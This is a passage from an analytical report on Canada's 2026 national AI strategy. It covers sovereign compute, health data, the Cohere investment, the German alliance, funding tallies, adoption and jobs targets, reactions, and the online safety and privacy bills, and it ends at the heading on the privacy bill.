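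The 850 MW was also still a proposal in June, when ISED described the partnerships as "being finalized". A data centre that can grow to 100 MW may open much smaller. If each one had 100 MW, the developers would need eight or nine of them for the 850 MW.

The government plans to rely on private money for most of this construction, which would cost tens of billions of dollars at full size. It intends to attract that money with its own computing work and that of large industrial companies. A department or a bank can serve as an anchor customer by signing a long contract that the developer can borrow against. The customer takes on a risk, because under a ten-year contract it would have to keep paying even if cheaper or better computing became available elsewhere. ISED also promises to continue with more than $2 billion in existing federal compute investments.

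The public supercomputer is a separate project for researchers and smaller companies, who could not easily rent a large share of a commercial data centre. ISED wants it by 2031 and calls it "world-leading" without giving a speed or a size. McLauchlan reports that the program is worth $890 million and that Solomon expected to name the university, non-profit organization or consortium that would run it "early in the new year". Solomon also said Canada would be open to connecting the finished machine to the European network.

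### Power and water

When the pillars came out in April, Sonja Solomun objected that Canada had no real framework for the environmental effects of data centres. In June, ISED responded mainly by citing Canada's electricity supply and climate. More than 83% of the country's electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources, chiefly hydro, nuclear and wind. ISED writes that such power can cut a data centre's operating emissions by up to 90%. The cold climate reduces the energy needed for cooling, and ISED argues that it also reduces the water needed.

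Provinces differ widely from the national average. Quebec generates almost all its electricity from hydropower, while Alberta still relies heavily on natural gas, so the same data centre would cause far more emissions in Alberta than in Quebec. ISED doesn't restrict the sovereign data centres to provinces with clean power.

Timing is a harder problem because the compute figures are for 2030, while the government plans to double the country's electricity infrastructure by 2050. ISED writes that the power available for large AI projects is "limited today". Data centres drawing 5.5 GW continuously would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 8% of what Canada now generates. While the grid expands, they would compete for power with the homes, vehicles and factories that the government also wants to run on electricity.

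ISED promises to link new data centres to clean energy expansion, "robust environmental standards" and benefits for local communities. But none of the chapter's key actions sets such a standard, requires companies to report their water use or assigns the cost of new power lines. Solomun's objection still applies, although the government now acknowledges the subject.

### Health data and research chairs

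ISED also treats data as part of the sovereign foundation, because a country with its own computers but no usable data would still struggle to build its own AI. It starts with health care, where Canada's public system produces large amounts of data that hospitals and provinces keep in separate systems.

Two projects get $100 million each. The Health Sector Data Space, with the Canadian Institute for Health Information, will link standardized datasets for clinical trials, research on health services and measurement of their performance. The other project will expand VITAL, which connects clinical data from hospitals in several provinces, to five more. Researchers in several provinces already use AI to predict heart disease and detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. These AI tools need many cases to learn from, and a single hospital may have too few, particularly of rare diseases.

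ISED hopes companies will build products on the platforms, and it promises strong privacy protections. It does not say whether patients could refuse to have their records included or what companies would pay for access. The key actions also do not require either platform to run on sovereign compute, so a hospital network could end up pooling its records on a foreign cloud service, an arrangement the chapter warns about.

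For talent, the government will increase the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts it has funded since 2017, from 130 to nearly 200. ISED also plans to expand the Global Talent Stream, a fast route to work permits for skilled workers, and make it easier to combine with permanent residency. The chapter includes no budget for either promise. The researchers would bring students and ideas, but nothing requires them or their students to stay in Canada or start companies there. ISED treats that as a separate problem.

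### Public shares in AI companies

ISED writes that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country. Moving is often sensible because American customers and investors are close and plentiful. The chapter on companies proposes money, cheaper computing and government contracts to encourage more start-ups to stay.

The money comes mainly from a new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund. It will offer growth capital and "at times" allow the federal government to take equity stakes, which means buying shares. For example, if an AI company valued at $80 million raises $20 million, half of it from the fund, the company is then worth $100 million and the fund owns 10%. If the company issues no more shares and later sells for $500 million, the fund receives $50 million. If the company fails, the fund loses its $10 million. With a loan, the government would get only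 its money back plus interest, and with a grant it would get nothing back.

ISED says that France, Japan and the United States also buy shares in their technology companies. It argues that government shareholdings help a company attract private investors and stay in Canada. But a minority owner can usually be outvoted, so the government would also need a written condition about the headquarters to keep a company in the country. ISED sets out no such conditions for the fund, and no rules for choosing companies or setting the price. It says the Canada Strong Fund, the new sovereign wealth fund, could also invest where appropriate.

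The second form of help is an extra $700 million for the Compute Access Fund, which grew out of the $300 million the government set aside in 2024 to help firms pay for computing time. A small company that wants to train a model to recognize crop diseases has to rent processors, often from an American cloud company. If the fund covered half of a $400,000 bill for Canadian compute, the company would save $200,000, and a Canadian data centre would gain a customer. ISED promises "affordable sovereign compute" but does not say what share of the bill the new money will cover. The subsidy will work poorly if firms have few Canadian data centres to choose from, because the operators could then raise their prices.

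As an anchor customer, the government would give a company revenue without taking shares in it. ISED adds a reason not given in April, "validation" for exports. A ministry or bank abroad that is considering Canadian software will want to know whether Canada's own government uses it. ISED intends to rely on the Buy Canadian policy but sets no amount or share of AI purchases. A company can become too dependent on the government if it spends years adapting its product to federal rules that no other buyer has.

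The chapter also includes support for earlier-stage companies, with $130 million going to the national institutes for programs that turn research into businesses. ISED highlights the Venture Scientist Fund, which Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched in January 2026 with US$100 million for more than 55 companies. That averages less than US$2 million per company, which is enough to start a business but far too little to train a large model.

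### Cohere and LawZero

ISED presents two organizations as proof that Canada works "at the frontier of AI". Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells language models only to businesses and governments, especially those such as banks and hospitals that cannot let sensitive data leave their control. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing AI that is safe by design and could oversee companies' AI agents. Both organizations had a member on Solomon's task force.

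The description of Cohere as one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world is generous, because the term usually refers to the makers of the most capable models, and Cohere is still trying to catch up with them. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, describes Cohere's merger with a German company as an attempt to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. ISED praises LawZero's non-profit structure for protecting the research from market pressure, yet in the same part of the chapter it hopes that such research will be "scaled commercially".

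On 29 October 2026, within five months of the strategy, Carney announced that the government would buy up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on the company's commitments. Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, spend at least $1.7 billion on additional computing infrastructure there, keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, calls the purchase a big step toward digital sovereignty, though the government will not own the full stake until it has made every payment.

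The shares are part of a funding round in which Cohere hopes to raise up to $7 billion. The company says the round would value it at $35.7 billion, so the government's full investment would buy about 4.5% of it. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) lists the other investors.

| Investor | Position in the October 2026 round |
|---|---|
| Schwarz Group, a German retail group | Leads the round, having committed US$600 million earlier |
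| Government of Canada | New investor, up to $1.6 billion (US$1.14 billion) |
| Bell Ventures, the investment arm of the Canadian telephone company | New investor |
| Bullhound Capital | New investor |
| Nvidia | Earlier investor |
| Inovia Capital | Earlier investor |
| Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco | Earlier investor |

In addition to its ties to Schwarz in Germany, Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in April 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The two signed an agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). In its announcement, Cohere (2026) promised to invest in Canada and Germany and to adopt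 "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

Carney's condition about the headquarters is weaker than it sounds, because Cohere can keep a headquarters in Toronto while moving some of the important work to Berlin. The commitments on jobs and computing are firmer because they have numbers and dates. But a good part of the $1.7 billion for computing will probably go to Nvidia, which would profit as both a supplier and a shareholder.

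The purchase renewed the argument about picking winners that had divided the task force. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, describes it as probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company, more than three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund. Many technology leaders celebrated it. Policy experts questioned such a large bet on one company, and venture capitalists wanted to know which milestones Cohere had to meet and how much control the government would get.

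Cohere's growth is one argument for the purchase. The company reported that in a year its recurring revenue had risen by more than 165% and its number of customers had grown twentyfold, to 300. That implies it had about 15 customers a year earlier, so the pace is impressive but the record is short. The private investors provide some reassurance about the price, since they are risking their own money. Critics can still object that the government could have spread $1.6 billion over dozens of smaller companies.

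Well before the strategy, ministers had made clear that they wanted to build Canadian champions. Scott recalls that in the fall of 2025 Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, promised to build Cohere and "make it a Canadian champion". After the purchase, Solomon told BetaKit that it would not be the last. In *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*, Nichols (2026) reports that Champagne, the finance minister, also expected the state to do more to create champions.

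### The Sovereign Technology Alliance

The chapter on partnerships centres on the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which grew out of a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance started in December 2025. On 14 February 2026, Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, signed a declaration of intent on AI in Munich and launched the new alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

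ISED wants the members to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, carry out joint research and agree on how to evaluate AI systems. They would also open government contracts to one another's companies, which is the most practical of the aims. A Canadian firm that has outgrown its home market could sell to German ministries, and a merged Cohere would count as a domestic company in both countries. Common evaluations would also help smaller firms, since they could have a product tested once instead of in each country.

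Nine months after the launch, the alliance still appeared to have only two members, Canada and Germany. Solomon spoke in Berlin in early November at a session on building the alliance and met ministers from France and the Netherlands and the Swiss federal chancellor. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still calls it Canada and Germany's alliance in *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) and announces no new member. Norway is a likely candidate. It issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) with Canada after the two countries' ministers met in February, but the statement does not make Norway a member.

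The main results so far are financial. Canada and Germany have both said they will invest in LawZero and support Cohere's growth after the merger. LawZero is a non-profit with no shares to sell, so "invest" presumably means a grant or something similar. In June the two governments agreed to work together on chip supply chains, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026). Shared models and joint procurement, the parts that would affect most companies, were still plans.

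ISED describes the alliance as a coalition of "aligned democracies", but other partners in the same chapter do not fit that description. The United Arab Emirates is investing sovereign wealth in Canadian data infrastructure and AI projects, and Qatar and Saudi Arabia are cooperating with Canada on AI. In April the government had not said whether it would choose the richest partners or the most democratic ones. In June it decided to work with both, which it can do because ISED's definition of sovereignty allows foreign investors to own infrastructure as long as Canadians control it.

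That definition suits Canadian exporters too. ISED describes a $5 billion plan by Hypertec, a Montreal company, to build one of Europe's largest sovereign AI networks, with more than 2 GW of capacity. Hypertec is a foreign owner to French or German customers, so its network would not count as sovereign if Europeans insisted on local ownership. Canada can object to such a rule more easily because it has not set one at home.

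### Open-source AI

The last group of promises concerns open-source AI, meaning models published for others to download, run and change. ISED promises to lead an international effort to fund such models in the public interest. It also plans an inventory and shared library of tools for researchers, non-profits and smaller businesses. The strategy sets no budget for the international effort or for the inventory and library.

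Open models solve part of the sovereignty problem cheaply. A clinic can run one on its own computer, so patient records need not leave the building. A foreign government cannot easily take back a model the clinic has already downloaded. The clinic still depends on the model's maker for better versions and needs someone to install the model and keep it secure. The model may also have values or gaps from its original training, although a skilled user can adjust it to some extent.

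The policy of promoting free models is in tension with the government's investment in Cohere, because it gets harder for Cohere to charge for its own models as the free ones improve. Cohere could still earn money from security, support and installation, which large customers often value more than the model itself.

### The case for sovereign AI and the case against it

Supporters of sovereign AI worry most about losing access to AI services. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on services from one foreign country, that country's government could gain leverage in a trade dispute just by threatening to cut them off. Supporters also worry about confidentiality, because a foreign court can order a foreign company to hand over data it holds. Finally, they argue that when Canadian companies rent foreign computing and models, money leaves the country and the engineers who learn to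 build the systems work elsewhere.

In an interview with Soltys for BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), Solomon likened AI to rural broadband and to the public broadcaster CBC, both of which the government supported so that all Canadians would have access. The CBC is an even better precedent for sovereignty than for access. Parliament created it in the 1930s partly because American stations dominated Canadian radio, and it gave Canadians an alternative without driving out American programs.

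Critics can answer that the cost is too high. At full size, the sovereign data centres alone would require tens of billions of dollars, mostly private money, and customers may have to pay more than they would to a hyperscaler, which operates at a much larger scale. If Canadian businesses use less AI as a result, the policy would work against the government's goal of adoption. The usual reply is that sovereignty, like insurance, is worth paying for even in years when nothing goes wrong. This argument is persuasive for defence, health records and the payment system, but much less so for a shop that uses AI to write product descriptions and could quickly switch suppliers.

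Scale is a separate difficulty, because a Canadian company with a few hundred customers can't spread the cost of a new model as widely as American companies that sell throughout the world. Cohere's supporters reply that it only needs a model that is good enough for office work and runs where the customer wants it, not the best model in the world. That may be right today, but it will be harder to defend if the gap widens and Canadian firms have to choose between a secure tool and a much more capable one. The alliance with Germany is meant to narrow the gap by sharing the costs, but Canada would then depend on the German government's decisions as well as its own.

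If Canada builds everything else at home but still needs Nvidia processors, critics can question the word "sovereign" and say that the country has only moved its dependence one step down the supply chain. Supporters can reasonably reply that a cloud service can stop overnight, while a processor in a Canadian building will keep working for years if its supplier cuts Canada off. That would give the government time to negotiate or find another supplier. The time would be limited, because AI chips go out of date quickly and data centre owners also need the manufacturer's software and spare parts.

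Canada has no plan to close this gap itself. ISED promises to strengthen chip design and production, and gives the National Research Council's photonics centre as its example. The centre makes components that use light to carry data, which are useful inside data centres but cannot replace graphics processors. ISED doesn't propose keeping a stock of spare chips, which would be a cheaper precaution.

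The dispute is partly about which uses of AI to protect. Sovereign data centres would meet 15% of the estimated commercial need in 2030, which could be plenty if the most sensitive work went there first. ISED wants the data centres to serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients" and does not reserve their capacity for sensitive work, so a hospital might have to compete with a video game studio for space.

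## The money and the targets in the June strategy

The government attached no money to its six pillars in April, but in June it announced about $2.3 billion in new federal money for five of them. ISED presents that money alongside more than $6 billion from earlier announcements and gives no total for either. The Prime Minister's news release gives no total either.

### Counting the money

The table lists every sum of federal money in ISED's strategy. "New" means that the government first announced the money in June.

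| Pillar | Item | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protection | Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | New |
| 2. Skills | Creative Technology Program | $50 million | New |
| | CanCode | $30 million | Restated, April 2026 |
| | Job Bank | $50 million | Restated, 2025 budget |
| | AI training for energy workers at Amii | $9 million | Restated, September 2025 |
| 3. Adoption | Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | $500 million | New |
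| | AI Missions Program, health | $200 million | New |
| | LIFT | $500 million | Restated, April 2026 |
| 4. Compute, data and talent | Health Sector Data Space | $100 million | New |
| | VITAL | $100 million | New |
| | AI compute | More than $2 billion | Restated, 2024 and later |
| | Talent strategy for all fields | $1.7 billion | Restated, 2025 budget |
| 5. Companies | Compute Access Fund | $700 million | New |
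| | Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | New |
| | Commercialization at the national AI institutes | $130 million | New |
| | Venture capital measures | $1.75 billion | Restated, 2025 budget |
| | Elevate IP and IP Assist | $159 million | Restated, 2025 budget |
| 6. Partnerships | None | – | – |

The new items add up to $2.33 billion. A government spokesperson put "new and expanded funding" at $2.3 billion, according to a Canadian Press story in FIPA's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close adoption gap*. BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026) gives the same figure.

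Higher totals include money from April. ISED writes that Canada "will invest" $30 million in CanCode, but Hemmadi and Osman (2026) point out in *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* that the spring update had already renewed the program for two years with that sum. The update therefore contained a little money that later became part of the strategy, though its AI passage did not mention it. LIFT also dates from April. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) apparently counts both programs as new, for a total of $2.86 billion.

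The $200 million health mission appears to be separate from the two $100 million health data projects. The spokesperson's $2.3 billion works only if the government counted all three separately, and Carney also described the mission and the expansion of VITAL separately in his launch speech. If the mission were the two projects under another name, the new money would come to only $2.13 billion.

The $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute matches the sum from 2024, but the Canadian Press describes the June money as additional.

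Prime Minister Carney said in his published speech that "nearly $350 million" would go to expanding the three national AI institutes, increasing research and recruiting talent. The strategy has $130 million for the institutes and no budget for the new research chairs, so it is unclear what the other $220 million or so is for. It may be for the chairs, since CIFAR and the institutes had asked for $186 million in July 2025 to expand that program. The $220 million does not fit into the $2.3 billion total, so it may come from existing funds.

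ISED doesn't break the new money down by year, so readers can't tell how much companies and hospitals would get in the first year or the fifth.

More than half of the new money, $1.33 billion, is for companies, and another $700 million is for adoption. Protection gets about 2%, although ISED calls trust the "north star" of the strategy. The main promises on protection are laws, which cost much less than a compute subsidy, so this comparison is a little unfair. But a regulator to enforce them would need a budget, and the strategy does not include one.

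The package is almost the same size as the $2.4 billion package Trudeau announced in 2024, but more than four fifths of the 2024 money was for compute, including much for construction. In June 2026 the government announced no new money to build compute infrastructure. The $700 million for the Compute Access Fund will help companies rent it. Hemmadi and Osman report that the fund had awarded only $66 million of its original $300 million, to 44 companies, even though it was oversubscribed. Officials would have to approve applications much faster to spend another $700 million.

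The strategy gives no cost for some of its promises. The government did not say how much it would spend as an anchor customer, and its record of buying from innovative companies is poor. In February 2024, it made deep cuts to its last program for doing so, after departments had repeatedly spent less than they were supposed to. The strategy also leaves out the Liberals' 2025 election promise to refund 20% of what smaller businesses spend on adopting AI. The finance department was to study ways to get investors to put their gains from successful technology companies into new AI start-ups. Build Canada, a technology advocacy group, had called for a tax break of this kind. Such a break would reduce government revenue, but ISED does not estimate by how much.

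### From 12% of businesses to 60%

ISED wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from "12 percent today". The government based the target on OECD modelling, according to HCAMag's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*, but the strategy's list of targets has no footnotes. Meeting the target would take a rise of 48 percentage points over nine years, or about 5.3 points a year. ISED also says that 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026, which seems to imply a rise of only 2.5 points in the first year.

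Both figures come from a quarterly Statistics Canada survey of businesses that have employees. In the spring, the agency asks them whether they have used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. In the third quarter, it asks whether they plan to in the next 12 months. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2024) warned against comparing the two results directly, because the agency surveys different businesses each quarter.

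There is also some doubt about what the 14.5% measures. ISED treats it as the new total share of businesses using AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, a Statistics Canada study by Li and Liu, describes it as "an additional 14.5%", which would bring the total to almost 27%. The previous year's results fit ISED's reading better. In the third quarter of 2024, 13% of businesses planned to use AI, according to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* (2025), and the following spring 12.2% said they had. If the 13% had all been additional users, the spring figure would have been about 19%.

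In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), published a week after the strategy, 19.2% of businesses said they had used AI in the past year, up from 12.2% in 2025 and 6.1% in 2024. The latest increase was seven points in one year, while reaching the target from 19.2% would take about 5.1 points a year for eight years. ISED's "today" figure was therefore a year out of date, which made the target look harder than it was.

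The later years will probably be more difficult. In the same survey, 40% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. Unless some of them change their minds, the government can reach 60% only if all the rest use AI. Even the leading industry, information and culture, was at 42.3%, followed by finance and insurance at 40.4%. Construction was at 9.2%, and agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting at 4.5%. ISED writes that more than 80% of the largest farms use at least one digital tool or plan to, but those tools may not involve AI.

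The survey also gives reason to doubt that cheaper financing will be enough. Only 10.6% of businesses named cost as a barrier to using AI, and 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy. The second figure gives some support to ISED's argument that trust affects adoption, but far more businesses saw no use for the technology.

Other surveys produce different figures because they ask about different things.

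| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada, spring 2026 | Businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year | 19.2% |
| Privacy Commissioner's survey, figure for 2025 | Businesses that use AI in their operations | 16% |
| Business Development Bank of Canada, June 2026 | SMEs that use generative AI tools | 30% |
| ISED's strategy | SME owners who have tried generative AI tools | Nearly half |
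| ISED's strategy | SMEs that have adopted AI | About 8% |

A dentist who drafts a newsletter with a chatbot might be counted as an AI user by the bank but not by Statistics Canada, because the newsletter isn't the service she sells. The Privacy Commissioner's question is also broad, and Western Standard reports that most of the use reported in response was for routine administrative work.

ISED does not say where the 8% comes from. It uses the figure to show that Canada is behind Germany (26%) and France (18%). But ISED also writes that 99% of Canadian businesses are small or medium-sized, so the share of SMEs using AI must be almost the same as the share of all businesses using it. The 8% and the 12% therefore cannot both come from the same survey in the same year.

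This matters for judging the target because ISED words it in two ways. In one place, it says business adoption is to rise from 12% to 60%, which suggests it is using the Statistics Canada question. In another, it says 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools", and by the bank's measure SMEs are already halfway to that figure. In 2027, Statistics Canada will begin publishing new figures on business use of AI, which could make it even less clear which measure to use.

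### 250,000 jobs

The government's wording on jobs is also inconsistent. In its list of outcomes, ISED promises to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through AI adoption by 2031, but in the chapter on skills it projects "over 250,000". Carney said economic growth from the strategy "could lead to" these jobs.

The figure comes from government modelling. Officials told reporters before the launch that they had "done a high adoption scenario" to estimate the jobs in each sector, Ha reports. The strategy does not include the model or its assumed adoption rate. If adoption rose steadily from 12% to 60% by 2034, it would reach about 44% in 2031, when the jobs are due. ISED counts 150,000 jobs directly associated with AI today, so another 250,000 of the same kind would be an increase of more than 160% in five years.

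The 250,000 appears to be a count of jobs created, with no subtraction for jobs lost. In January, Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, projected that AI and automation could initially eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030 as businesses restructure. Officials would neither accept nor dispute that projection and said they would monitor displacement. The two figures come from different scenarios, so subtracting one from the other does not give a forecast of the net change in jobs. In Signal49's *Going All In on Automation* (2026), a stress test that assumes automation has its full effect, labour productivity grows by 40% and companies lay off workers. A federal skills program helped pay for that study.

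Surveys of businesses have not yet found that AI has greatly increased or reduced employment. In 2025, nearly 90% of businesses that used AI reported no change in their number of employees, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*. In 2026, about a third of AI users with 100 or more employees had hired people with AI skills, compared with 8.2% of those with one to four employees. Statistics Canada found that training existing staff was more common than hiring in both groups.

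### A 3% rise in GDP

ISED also expects AI to help raise GDP by 3%, "representing nearly $200 billion". Canada's economy produces roughly $3.2 trillion a year, so 3% is a little under $100 billion. Hemmadi and Osman explain that the $200 billion figure is higher because it is the total extra output up to 2031.

That makes the claim arithmetically possible. If AI raised GDP by 0.6% in the first year, 1.2% in the second and so on, up to 3% in the fifth, the extra output would total about $190 billion over four years and $290 billion over five. With a slower start, the five-year total could be $200 billion.

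ISED and Carney both gave the $200 billion figure without the word "cumulative". So did *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. Many readers probably took the figure for a yearly gain. ISED adds to the confusion by citing an estimate that generative AI alone could add $187 billion "annually" by 2030. That would be almost 6% of GDP, about twice the government's own target.

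It is also unclear how much of the gain would come from the strategy. ISED writes that broader AI adoption will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years that compounds to 1.5% to 5.6%, so Canada could get the whole 3% without the strategy. Carney called the $200 billion "additional", which suggests he meant a gain on top of this. If so, each dollar of new federal money would have to produce about $86 in extra output, which is hard to believe even with a lot of private investment.

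The jobs and GDP targets are also hard to reconcile. Higher labour productivity means more output for each hour of work. A more productive company can lower its prices, sell more and create jobs, or it can make the same amount with fewer people. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute said the government "takes it on faith" that adoption will lead to productivity gains and prosperity. Her comment is in a Globe and Mail article that appears as CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026).

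### Reactions to the strategy

Opposition politicians criticized the strategy's claims about jobs as well as its lack of detail. Melissa Lantsman said the Conservatives did not believe the promise of 90,000 jobs for young people when Canada had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January. Those losses were in the whole economy, so they are weak evidence against a program of subsidized placements. Don Davies, the New Democrats' parliamentary leader, called the strategy "reckless" and expected mass adoption of AI to eliminate jobs. Unions had wanted laws requiring employers to warn workers before introducing AI and to retrain those who lost their jobs to it, but the strategy contains neither requirement.

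In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026), a law professor, writes that Canada will never outspend the market on AI, so its main contribution has to be good law. He approves of the spending on health data and the support for open-source AI, and thinks the government was justified in dropping an AI act like the European Union's. But he notes that government adoption programs have a poor record. He calls the strategy "AI Strategy 1.0", objecting that the government has done the easy part and ISED has put off the hard decisions, such as whether companies must disclose which works they used to train their models.

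*Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?* (Rieger, 2026) quotes a post by Taylor Owen, a member of Solomon's task force, who said that putting substantive protections into the strategy would have shown Canadians that their rights were a core part of the country's AI ambitions. Helen Hayes of Simon Fraser University objected to treating distrust as a lack of knowledge. "Literacy is not a substitute for safety," she said, since a course on AI does not make a badly tested system safer.

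Several people in the technology industry complained that the strategy lacked focus. Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, called it "hype, spray and pray". Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators saw useful measures but no clear plan for helping companies grow. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada objected to "a dozen new programs" when founders already had to navigate more than 130 innovation programs. Her complaint applies more to the number of promises than to the money, because about $1.35 billion of the $2.33 billion goes to four existing programs. Intellectual property lawyer Jim Hinton saw no credible way for Canada to own the rights to the technology.

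Much of the praise came from organizations that could benefit. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the Canadian Tech Growth Fund would help keep start-ups in the country. Bell, which was building a large data centre in Saskatchewan, welcomed the support for Canadian champions. The leaders of Mila and Amii were positive, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Benjamin Bergen, who by then led the venture capital industry's association, praised the strategy's ambition. OpenAI, an American company with no obvious interest in Canadian sovereignty, responded favourably, perhaps because getting more people to use AI would help its sales.

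Other supporters were more cautious. Louis Têtu of the software company Coveo, who had served on the task force, said it was "really critical" to put adoption at the centre. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist and fellow task force member, thought the growth fund could work if the government invested alongside experienced venture capital firms instead of choosing companies itself. According to Hemmadi and Osman, he was generally encouraged but found some measures too vague to judge.

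Solomon called the plan a "pro-worker job strategy". When CTV pressed him on job losses, he acknowledged that AI could be "disruptive" and pointed to the money for training and education. A senior official said the government expected to achieve most of the outcomes by 2031 and would give details of the growth fund in the coming months. Carney promised more information on the privacy and online safety laws within weeks.

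## Privacy, online safety and AI safety after June 2026

The government introduced both laws promised under its first pillar within two weeks of releasing the strategy. Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced the online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June 2026, and Evan Solomon introduced the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June. The bills were among the government's last actions before the summer break (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Critics who had complained on 4 June that the strategy promoted AI without safeguards could now examine two detailed bills.

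| | C-34, Safe Social Media Act | C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | House committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year | At second reading in the House, with no debate before the summer break |
| Main duties | Protect children, reduce harmful content, publish safety plans | Get consent, run a privacy program, explain automated decisions |
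| Regulator | New Digital Safety Commission | A commissioner within the same commission |
| Highest penalties | $10 million or 3% of global revenue; $20 million or 5% for offences | $10 million or 3%, and $25 million or 5% |
| AI chatbots | Specific duties | General rules on personal information |
| Deepfakes | Removal of sexual deepfakes from social media, labels on some other synthetic content | General rules on personal information |
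| Children's data | Mostly left to C-36 | Companies must treat it as sensitive |
| Surveillance pricing | Not covered | Covered as an unfair use of data, with guidance to follow |

### The online safety bill

Bill C-34 would set duties for social media and chatbot companies and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. Cabinet could extend some of these duties to other kinds of websites that pose a significant risk to children. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists seven kinds of harmful content, the same seven as in the lapsed Bill C-63. They include content that pushes a child toward self-harm, content used to bully a child, and incitement to violence.

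The strictest rule concerns child sexual abuse material and intimate images posted without consent, including sexual deepfakes. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, says a social media company would have to make them inaccessible within 24 hours of finding them or receiving a report. The duties don't extend to private messages. If a student sent a faked nude picture of a classmate to 30 friends in a private chat, the platform wouldn't have to remove it under these rules, and the classmate would have to rely on the school, the police or a court.

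C-34 regulates other deepfakes less strictly. A fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime is not one of the seven harms unless it also, for example, incites violence. The platform might have to label it as synthetic, but could leave it up. In June the government promised to protect elections from AI misinformation, and C-34 does little to keep that promise beyond the labelling requirement.

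The commission could order a company to comply and impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and $10 million for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, or half its annual revenue. Courts could impose higher penalties, up to $20 million or 5% of global revenue, for offences such as defying an order. Companies could defend themselves by showing due diligence.

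MPs debated the bill for several days in October and then sent it to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller told the committee he was open to amendments and has shown interest in adding large gaming platforms such as Roblox. With a Liberal majority, he can largely decide which amendments pass.

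Much of the argument is about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The commission could exempt platforms with adequate safeguards, but the ban might start before the commission is ready to do so. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission can review the companies' safety plans. Her proposal would also mean fewer people have to prove their age. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults by checking their search and posting history, while anyone close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. Companies would therefore collect more sensitive information about many children.

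The ban may also face a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement the justice minister must prepare for every government bill, lists freedom of expression first among the rights that C-34 engages. The statement does not settle whether the ban is constitutional, and a court would probably look closely at how the exemptions work in practice. In August, a French court blocked a similar ban for children under 15.

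The Conservatives have concentrated on hate speech and want the bill to use the criminal law's stricter definition, because they fear that platforms facing large fines will delete lawful posts to be safe. C-34 requires platforms to address hate speech in their safety plans, for instance by no longer recommending it, but does not require them to remove it. Taylor Owen, the former task force member, asked Conservative MPs whether he had a Charter right "to receive amplified information".

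Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the government has left dozens of important questions to later regulations. One MP argued that a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. The lapsed AI and Data Act had the same weakness. C-34 is better because it sets out most of the duties in its text. But MPs can't yet tell which companies it would cover, since regulations will set how many users a service must have before the law applies.

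### The privacy bill

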